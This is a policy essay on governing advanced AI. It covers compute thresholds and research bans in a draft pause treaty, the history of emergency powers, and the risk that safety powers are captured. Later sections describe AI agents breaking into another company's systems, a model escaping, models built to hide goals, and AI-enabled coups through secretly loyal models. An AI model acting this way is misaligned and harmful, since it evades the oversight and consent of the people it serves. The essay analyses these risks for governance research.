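The treaty would therefore ban even models trained with a little over a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the models that were near the frontier in August 2025, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and they wanted a margin for better methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations now will take 10^22 in three years. To keep covering that ability, the Commission would have to lower the EU's threshold to 10^22, the level at which inspections begin under the treaty.

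Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. If each developer had trained two or three of them, the treaty's training ban would affect roughly 20 to 50 organisations.

The rule on clusters would affect far more, but any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose the world has computing power equal to 20 million H100s, and 5% of it is in clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips. If those clusters average 100 chips, there are 10,000 of them, and if they average 30, there are about 33,000. Some owners have several clusters, so the rule might reach 5,000 to 30,000 organisations, including universities, hospitals, banks and film studios. Most of these organisations would never have tried to train a frontier model.

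If compute needs fall threefold a year, the 16-chip limit has to drop below a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. If they fall tenfold a year, it has to do so in less than 15 months. Scher and colleagues write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them is "certainly not morally desirable". They agree with Hanson that falling compute needs would make the controls spread, and they propose to stop the decline by banning the research that drives it.

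The draft also makes its controls easy to expand. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the definition of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, initially the only members of the governing council, both approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to revise compute limits quickly, and suggest adjusting them when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, by contrast, an official could only raise the thresholds. A law that lets officials lower a threshold by themselves lets them extend its controls to more people without a vote.

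Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Six months earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two of them (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had rated the risk of bad lock-in the same, "Mid", for a global halt and for a lightly regulated world like today's, and "High" only for a race led by the US government. The two positions are consistent if today's arrangements are likely to turn into such a race, which Barnett and Scher consider a real possibility.

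The treaty would let people keep running existing models. In August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence very much, so Scher and colleagues thought it enough to control training. Peter Barnett explains that if this changes, governments would have to monitor small clusters and what people do with them, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. In the past year, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, which makes it harder to be confident that controls on training would be enough.

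### An early warning about compute governance

Sastry and colleagues described many of these dangers in February 2024, in a paper that mostly favours governing compute. They pointed out that monitoring computation can expose private life, because computers are now part of people's health care, politics and friendships. Central control over compute could also help officials suppress dissent, and powerful companies might use it for their own ends. They advised governments to exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, review thresholds at least yearly, and keep compute controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards.

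Some of the reassurance Sastry and colleagues offered no longer holds. They pointed to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose main reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was so high that only large companies could reach it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The treaty's lower threshold is 10,000 times lower than the order's, and many university labs could afford to cross it. Sastry and colleagues had foreseen that dangerous computing might become hard to separate from ordinary computing, and said governments might then have to rely more on other tools.

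They also described a danger that nobody would detect by counting chips. Researchers had used $200 and a single chip to retrain Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, so that it answered most harmful requests.

### Could the controls stay narrow?

One way to keep compute controls narrow is to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The compute used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the cost of such a run rises about 3.3 times a year. Only a few developers can afford that, so a rule for the largest runs would still cover only a handful of companies.

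A rising threshold makes sense if the danger comes from whichever models are strongest, and those models can hold weaker ones in check. It does not help with a model that can design a biological weapon, which may be just as dangerous when better models exist. Hanson also objects that if the rules held the frontier back, everyone else would catch up with it, and the number of regulated developers would grow after all. A rising threshold therefore suits reporting and testing much better than it suits a pause.

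Governments could instead watch only the largest data centres. Peter Barnett notes that relatively few sites hold the vast majority of AI computing power. The draft treaty's timetable starts with clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, then moves to those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over two years. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find, but think those below 100 might be quite difficult. A legislature could adopt only the first two stages.

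That would leave a gap, but it might not matter for some time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train today. An unmonitored cluster of 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 in a year, or roughly a thirtieth of that. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a year of computing on the cluster would be enough to train such a model in about three years. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take about 18 months. The 10^27 is only an assumption, but someone drafting a narrow measure can use the same calculation to choose its expiry date.

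*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast, so a gain expected in two years would take four. However, Epoch AI observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that slowing compute growth would delay progress by less than this.

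Hanson doubts that a delay would teach us much, because people mostly learn to control things by working with real examples. One of his readers replied that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, and could use a delay to apply safety ideas they already have. This is a good argument for a short pause but a much weaker one for a long pause, and Barnett and Scher think the necessary understanding could take decades.

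The length of the pause also determines which controls governments need. Peter Barnett thinks they would probably have to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A government that promised a long pause with no limits on research probably couldn't keep both promises.

### Why research bans threaten more than chip counts do

The draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Its technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

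To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people essential to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft's commentary says penalties may need to be severe, and suggests that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

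Inspectors of research have to ask people what they are working on, whom they have told and what they meant to achieve, whereas inspectors can count chips without knowing what the owner believes. It is also hard to tell which research is banned, because a better training method may begin as ordinary statistics, and the draft leaves room to add fields such as brain-inspired AI. Scientists who aren't sure what is banned will tend to avoid anything close to it, so the ban will discourage lawful work too.

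Peter Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do research. Inspectors would then have to look at what people ask their models to do, so a rule aimed at a few thousand specialists would give them a reason to read everyone's requests.

The United States has tried to control ideas before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this rule was constitutional. Until 1996, arms export rules also restricted the spread of encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban on publishing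 training methods would face a serious First Amendment challenge, while a register of chips probably would not. Chinese researchers would have no comparable protection.

A research ban can also make itself harder to end. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once scientists had a record, over several years, of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. But until then, the treaty's technical body would decide what research was legal, and this would influence what evidence anyone could gather about whether the restrictions were still needed. A scientist who suspected that the danger had passed might need the body's permission to run the experiment that could prove it.

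## Checking what starts and ends emergency powers

Emergency powers, like the draft treaty's research ban, are meant to end when the danger does. Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies since the 1970s, so there is plenty of evidence on how well they keep that promise.

### The five steps of an emergency power

Most emergency powers work in roughly the same way:

1. A law names a trigger, such as a war, an earthquake or an "unusual and extraordinary threat".
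2. An official, usually the president or prime minister, declares that the trigger has occurred.
3. The declaration releases powers that lawmakers wrote in advance, for instance to freeze bank accounts or requisition trucks.
4. After a fixed period, someone decides whether to renew the declaration.
5. The emergency ends because nobody renews it, or because a legislature, a court or the official who declared it puts a stop to it.

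The argument for emergency powers is that lawmakers can't foresee every crisis and may be too slow when one comes. Elizabeth Goitein, who runs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, accepts this in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, provided that the powers last only until the emergency passes or Congress has time to act.

Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency*, a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, and 99 countries were under one at once in early May 2020. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, argues that constitutions cover the start of an emergency in far more detail than its end.

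### Why Congress rarely ends a national emergency

In 1976 a US Senate committee was dismayed to find four national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which ended the powers those four had activated. For later emergencies, the president must issue a formal declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. The declaration expires after a year unless he renews it. The Act doesn't define an emergency, so in practice the president decides whether one exists.

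Congress meant to keep control over when emergencies end, so the original Act let a simple majority in each house end one by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed this check in 1983 when it decided *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. The House of Representatives had used a similar power to order the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former student whom an immigration judge had allowed to stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal position only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

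Under a 1985 amendment to the National Emergencies Act, Congress needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto that resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

President Trump tested the new rule in 2019. Congress had refused to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency and took the money from military construction. "I didn't need to do this," he told reporters, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023 despite President Biden's opposition, as the Heritage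 Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* points out, but Biden signed that resolution.

Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told senators that the number of emergencies had grown from four in 1976 to 43. It has since reached 54, according to law professor Elena Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* in Notice & Comment. One of them, over Iran, dates from 1979.

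These totals overstate the problem, because most of the emergencies are sanctions programmes, and an old emergency aimed at a foreign warlord, for example, affects few Americans. Healy found that 69 of the 78 declarations since 1977 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block transactions and freeze assets when a threat comes largely from abroad.

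But presidents have started to declare emergencies over domestic matters. Chachko counts 16 declarations in 15 years that were wholly or partly domestic, 13 of them in the last five. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared 11 in four years. A declaration makes 137 statutory provisions available, including powers to shut down communications facilities. Presidents have apparently never used most of these provisions, so the main evidence that they are safe is past restraint.

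South Korea's constitution makes emergency powers much easier to end. The president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 members had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The rule may not have been enough by itself. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also credits the crowds of protesters, the parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces.

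### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared that trade deficits were an emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that this power does not include imposing tariffs. They noted that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it does so explicitly and with limits. The customs agency expects to refund about $166 billion.

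The ruling addressed the powers that an emergency declaration gives the president, but not when he may declare one. Ilya Somin (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, observes that the Court has blocked several recent uses of emergency power without deciding whether an emergency existed. Somin, a law professor who helped to bring the tariff case, wants judges to also examine whether the facts show an emergency. So a court might block what a president did under an AI emergency declaration, but it would probably not rule that there was no emergency.

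Courts are also slow compared with most emergencies. The US government had collected emergency tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled on them. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers against truckers who were blocking roads to protest COVID-19 rules, and banks could freeze their accounts without a court order. That emergency lasted nine days, but a federal judge didn't rule it unreasonable until January 2024. A government can refund a tariff with interest, but an AI company that loses customers during a halt may never get them back.

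Judges can be quicker when someone's liberty is at stake. The Supreme Court intervened within weeks when Trump used a wartime law from 1798 to deport alleged gang members, but an American citizen held at Guantanamo after 2001 waited about three years for it to intervene.

Chachko proposes a rule called "authority-matching". If a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, and a narrower law normally governs the subject, courts should presume that Congress did not mean the broad law to override the narrow one. The rule would make a detailed AI statute more valuable, because it would make IEEPA harder to use to avoid the statute's safeguards. The rule would not obviously have helped Anthropic in June, since the Commerce Secretary's letter relied on ordinary export law and required no emergency.

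### Do emergencies cause democracies to decline?

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the best-known study of this question, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), reported 59% for the same number of countries and the same years. Both editions found a higher risk, but the size of the estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the analysis is done.

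A 75% increase can still leave the risk fairly low. If 4% of democracies would otherwise start to decline in a given year, the rate under an emergency would be 7%.

The correlation could also arise even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose 80 of 100 democracies have ordinary leaders and a 2% chance of decline in a year, while the other 20 have would-be autocrats and a 10% chance. Ten of the ordinary leaders and eight of the would-be autocrats declare an emergency, which has no effect. Among the 18 countries under an emergency, the average risk is (10 × 2% + 8 × 10%) / 18, or about 5.6%. Among the other 82, it is (70 × 2% + 12 × 10%) / 82, or about 3.2%. The risk is 75% higher under an emergency because would-be autocrats are more likely to declare one.

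Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or past instability, but they can't directly measure a leader's intentions. The crisis behind an emergency, such as a coup attempt, might also damage democracy on its own. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this by saying that an emergency, like a fever, may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test because politicians can't cause events such as earthquakes. One dataset covers up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and scores each constitution on six features. Three concern how easily the government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent and on what grounds. The other three concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the press. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people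 died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency power. Whether the government declared an emergency made no clear difference.

Constitutional clauses that grant larger emergency powers are unlikely to cause earthquake deaths themselves. Countries with such clauses may also have worse building inspectors or more corrupt officials, and the comparison can remove only some of those differences. Still, the result does not support the idea that larger emergency powers save lives.

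In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied how quickly countries regained their earlier level of civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, and some countries may never have fully recovered.

Governments also break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13%. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers or kept it in force past the time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more unlawful emergencies than natural disasters did. Among 97 emergencies over domestic events, the paper found more violations where the constitution listed more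 grounds for declaring an emergency. An AI incident would probably resemble turmoil more than a flood, because people would disagree about what had happened and who was to blame.

Part of this pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, report that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. This may be because autocrats rarely need to break rules they wrote for themselves. Whatever the reason, people drafting emergency laws in well-governed countries shouldn't assume that frightened officials will follow them.

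### How four emergencies ended

France declared an emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, as terrorists were killing 130 people in and around Paris. Police could search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Within weeks the government had used this second power against at least 24 climate activists before a summit in Paris. President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency instead.

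France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after six extensions, but only because a new law had moved milder versions of its main powers into the ordinary legal code. Searches now needed a judge's approval, and the minister could confine someone to a town but not to a house. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

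Indira Gandhi's emergency in India began on 25 June 1975, thirteen days after a court annulled her election to parliament for breaking campaign rules. The official ground was "internal disturbance". Her government jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press, postponed elections and amended the constitution to stop judges from reviewing the declaration. In January 1977 she called an election, perhaps because she expected to win. She lost, and the emergency ended that March. The next parliament restored judicial review and replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion", a much narrower ground. India avoided lasting authoritarian rule partly because Gandhi misjudged the voters or was willing to risk losing, and no law can guarantee either.

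In Venezuela, the opposition won control of the legislature in December 2015. A month later, President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency. The legislature rejected the decree, but a supreme court full of his allies upheld it. The constitution limited the emergency to 60 days, with one 60-day extension. Maduro renewed it repeatedly for years, ruling by decree while the legislature lost its influence, as The Fulcrum's *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* recounts. The deadline was clear, but no one independent of the president could enforce it.

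Venezuela's turn towards autocracy began before the emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute dates it to 1999, when Hugo Chávez began to take over the courts and the electoral authority. The institute's study of five former or damaged democracies found that emergencies sped up their decline. Because all five were already in decline, the study can show how emergencies contribute to a collapse but not how often they do. The institute notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

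By contrast, after American governors used old emergency laws to close businesses and schools in 2020, many state legislatures cut the governors' powers. Pennsylvania had a problem much like the one *Chadha* created. Its legislature voted to end the governor's emergency in June 2020, but the state supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution so that an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority of the legislature can end it sooner. These disputes were not only partisan, since in Ohio a Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto to limit his powers.

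Everyone could see what the governors did. A parent knew the school was closed and could judge whether it should be. The drawback of this kind of correction is that a legislature angry about the last emergency may remove a power that people will need in the next one.

### Higgs's ratchet and the reply

The best-known account of the ratchet is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argued that the US government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. New agencies acquired staff and clients who wanted to keep them, and the public got used to a larger state. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to about $3 billion in the mid-1920s. Even adjusted for inflation, that was more than double the prewar level, partly because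 the government had war debts to service.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied to ratchet arguments of this kind in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), though they were concerned more with civil liberties than with the size of government. They doubted that any mechanism works in only one direction. Inertia might preserve the freedoms people had before a crisis as easily as it preserves an emergency power. If every crisis since the 1790s had permanently removed some liberty, Americans would have very little left, yet courts protect speech far better now than they did in 1918. Posner and Vermeule also pointed out that a power may survive because it proved useful.

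The two sides could both be right, because budgets can grow while free speech improves. They really differ over how much state power lapses between crises. Suppose each crisis adds 3 units of power. If nothing lapses, the total keeps rising forever. If a quarter of the total lapses before each new crisis, it levels off at 12 units, because a quarter of 12 is the 3 units that the next crisis adds back. Some powers lapse much sooner than others. Section 215 lapsed after 18 years, while the emergency over Iran has lasted for more than 45.

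Emergency declarations may not be the main danger. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism might weaken a democracy and tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the growth of a repressive state apparatus and the rise of populist politics. If AI incidents work the same way, an agency with permanent inspectors could do more damage to democracy over time than a president with a 90-day decree.

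### Why takeover risk makes a poor trigger

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (October 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could normalise the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any emergency occurs. He does not dismiss the possibility of a real emergency, and in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) he studied how state governments could continue to function after an AI disaster.

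Political debate about AI already uses the language of emergency. On 9 September Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring warnings from AI insiders. In November California published recommendations that include the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* finds that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" has a stated standard of evidence. Whoever holds the power would therefore have to decide under pressure what these terms mean.

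A precise trigger has a different drawback, because repeated incidents may keep extending the emergency. Suppose a law allowed a 90-day emergency whenever an AI model acted outside its test environment, and each new incident restarted the 90 days. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 10 July, which would have started an emergency lasting until 8 October. Another model's escape on 20 September would have extended it to 19 December.

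If incidents occur at random, *m* days apart on average, and the clock runs for *T* days, the average length of such an emergency is *m* × (e^(*T*/*m*) − 1) days. With a 90-day clock and an incident every 60 days on average, the emergency lasts about 209 days. If incidents happen twice as often, it lasts about 573 days, or 19 months, which is nearly three times as long. As more people run AI agents, a trigger that seemed exceptional when lawmakers wrote it could produce an emergency that hardly ever ends.

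Takeover risk also has no visible end, unlike a flood or an earthquake. When engineers contain an escaped model, that incident is over, and an emergency declared over that model could end with it. But the broader risk remains because other companies are training stronger models, so a government could extend an emergency over "the risk of AI takeover" for decades without acting in bad faith.

Much of the evidence would also be secret. It might be classified test results, a company's internal logs or details of a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Voters could see that schools were closed in 2020 and that the pandemic was receding, but they would have to take an official's word for what a model had done in a laboratory.

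Finally, a successful order to halt a dangerous model looks the same as a false alarm, because no disaster follows in either case. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model left running has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within a year. If officials leave it running and nothing happens, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. If they halt it, nothing happens whether it was dangerous or not, so a quiet year leaves the chance at 10%. That year is equally consistent with supporters' claim that the order worked and critics' claim that it was never needed. Programmers had this argument after 1 January 2000, when the computer failures they had spent years preventing mostly did not occur.

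Researchers could still learn something by testing the halted model in isolation. If an order also stopped those tests, they would lose evidence that might justify lifting the order.

### Why officials might still need to act first

Some AI incidents would move faster than any court or legislature. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Suppose an escaped agent doubled its number of copies every six hours. An official would face two copies after six hours, but 4,096 after waiting three days for a hearing.

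The costs can also favour acting first. If a three-day halt costs a company and its customers $400 million, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $1 trillion, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. At the same daily cost, a 90-day halt would cost $12 billion and have to lower the chance by more than 1.2%. The case for acting quickly is therefore strong for the first few days, but a longer halt needs much better evidence. These sums leave out political harm, which could be large even in three days if the opposition depends on the halted service.

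Defenders of emergency action usually assume a country with working checks on power. One proposal on Notice & Comment would give courts a test for judging emergency measures, but only in stable democracies where judges actively review them and sunset provisions limit how long they last. Venezuela had a time limit and a supreme court in 2016 but would not have fit that description. A drafter therefore has to look at how a country's institutions behave as well as what its laws contain.

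The power to order a shutdown quickly is also of little use if nobody can carry out the order. Bureau of AI advises companies to document who can disable each important system, how long that takes and what else would stop working, and then to rehearse the shutdown. Without that preparation, an official might halt a dangerous model quickly and only then learn that a hospital was using it.

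## Judging who could seize the powers and whether they could be removed

Martial law failed in South Korea in 2024 partly because some of the soldiers sent to enforce it hesitated. Capture and permanence, the last two steps from a safety measure to lasting repression, depend heavily on whether people like those soldiers can still obstruct the orders they are given, and advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

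### What has limited past tyrannies

Tyrants have needed many people to cooperate with them. They have also been poorly informed, because frightened people hide what they think. They grow old and die, and most have had foreign rivals.

Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, ran into the first two limits within a day. On 21 December 1989 he called a mass rally in Bucharest, evidently expecting applause, and the crowd booed him on live television. The next day the army changed sides and he fled the capital.

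Better information might not have saved him. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 people, and knew a great deal about the opposition. Some 70,000 people still marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the security forces did not shoot.

Caplan thought new leaders did the most to end totalitarian rule, and some rulers have tried to delay succession by extending their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. All these limits can take decades to end a regime, and North Korea's has so far survived them.

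### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the first limit. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

The first is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If machines replace 40 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real officers influence one another, so one refusal may lead to others, or fear may keep them all obedient.

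The weakest step is that the government must first put such systems in charge of armed force, in full view of people who might object. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make military AI follow the law. But they also describe a case in which nobody openly builds a disloyal machine, and an army in a hurry instead trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when the two conflict.

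The second way is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would make their successors secretly loyal to him too, until the army was using one of them. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

A plot like this has to survive every inspection. If outside auditors had a 50% chance of catching it at each of four stages, it would go undetected about 6% of the time. If the developer were so far ahead that auditors had only a 10% chance at each stage, it would go undetected about 66% of the time. The danger therefore depends largely on how well auditors can detect a plot, which a safety regulator could improve.

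In the third case, a few people keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover. They might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. The step most likely to fail is keeping their lead long enough. In August OpenAI expected other developers to match its best models soon, but Forethought argues that the gap could widen sharply once AI does most AI research.

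All three depend on AI that surpasses top human experts at the relevant tasks, which Davidson and his co-authors described in April 2025 as far beyond what existed. AI has since closed some of that gap, at least in hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The first two also require a government or an army to deploy the systems widely, which is a political decision that people can still contest.

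### How AI could outlast the ruler

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and have institutions pursue them for millions of years or longer. AGI is AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can.

The mechanism starts with an AI system that understands a ruler's aims well enough to apply them to new situations. Because the system is digital, its keepers can store many copies and repair damage by comparing them. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point between checks. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, and the probability of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the probability falls to about 1 in 100 million. If a working system starts to drift from its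 original aims, the keepers can restart it from a stored copy. The institution also needs enough military and economic power to stop outsiders from interfering.

The argument assumes that engineers can make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they choose, which is harder than copying. Governments are considering preventive measures because nobody yet knows how to do this with very capable systems. A ruler who tried it too early might hand power to a system with aims of its own. Davidson and his co-authors describe the same danger in a coup, where the plotters win with the help of deceptive AI and then lose power to it. Better methods of control would therefore reduce the risk of takeover while making this kind of lock-in more feasible.

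The other weak step is dominance, because even a perfectly preserved regime can lose a war. AI could give a state a decisive military lead, but Caplan doubted that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to dominate the rest.

AI would also help a ruler gather information. The Stasi needed people to read its files, whereas a model could read everyone's messages. The model might still mislead him, because the people who train it may be afraid to let it report bad news. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology could also help resistance movements by making it easier to share information.

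### Six systems already in use

Governments can repress people without superhuman AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China, using audits, procurement notices, news investigations and official statements.

| System | Country | Official purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number plate cameras | United States | Policing | Users logged vague reasons for searches; still expanding |
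| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Operators had wide discretion; still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often; Amsterdam scrapped it |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target; use may have ended |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing in Xinjiang | Officials used it to target Uyghurs for detention; still expanding |
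| Sfera | Russia | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to detain protesters; still expanding |

Moscow introduced Sfera, its metro's facial recognition system, as a convenience for passengers, but its use expanded and then became political. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, and past demonstrators had reported being arrested before major holidays, when no protest had begun. In Xinjiang, the cameras were sophisticated, but authorities used simple rules to decide whom to detain, which was enough because no court blocked the detentions.

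Sania and colleagues found features that help repression in democracies as well as autocracies, including merged databases and human checks that existed mainly on paper. Centralised systems suit an autocrat because few people can block an order. But fragmented systems are hard to control. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities, and the data belongs to the businesses, residents' associations and other customers who collect it. Informal sharing has let federal agents get around state laws. Flock cannot detect abuse by its users, and nobody can shut down the whole network.

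Splitting a safety system among many agencies and contractors follows the usual advice to divide power and makes the system harder for one person to seize, but it can also leave a later government with no single place to switch it off. A drafter could divide the authority to use a system while making one named official responsible for closing it.

The study can't show how often state AI leads to repression. It examines six selected cases for features that help authoritarian practices and leaves the features that restrain them for later work. None of the six is an AI safety regulator. Still, the only system a government formally dismantled was one that outsiders had tested and whose pilot results were public.

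### What a safety apparatus would add

A would-be autocrat who wins an election already controls the police and the army. A safety agency would add to his power only if it gave him something they don't, such as a record of who has powerful AI, a legal way to stop others from using it, or control of the strongest models. How much he would gain depends on the agency's design.

| | Regulator that can only refuse | Regulator with staff and live data inside companies | Single state-run project |
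|---|---|---|---|
| What officials hold | A veto over releases or training | The veto, and early knowledge of models and possibly of users | The strongest models and the chips to run them |
| What a captor gains | Leverage over companies | Leverage and intelligence about opponents | Sole access to AI that could replace people |
| Who could still resist | Companies, courts, rival developers | The same, though officials would know their plans sooner | Mainly the project's own staff and board |

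A regulator that can only refuse approval has no models of its own, so capturing it does not give anyone an AI workforce. But whoever captured it could trade approvals for favours. Anthropic regained access to its market in June after promising to cooperate on releases, and a worse government might have asked for users' messages. Whoever captured the regulator could also create a monopoly, without nationalising anything, by refusing every developer except a friendly one.

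Officials placed inside AI companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would know what each model can do before the public does. If they could see live data, they might learn what opposition politicians and journalists ask a chatbot. They would also have the best chance of catching an executive who was building secret loyalty into a model. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk of that kind, and recommends more government oversight of frontier developers. Keeping inspectors out would therefore reduce the risk that officials seize power but increase the risk that executives do. The risk from inspectors depends heavily on whether they can only examine a model or can also copy and use it.

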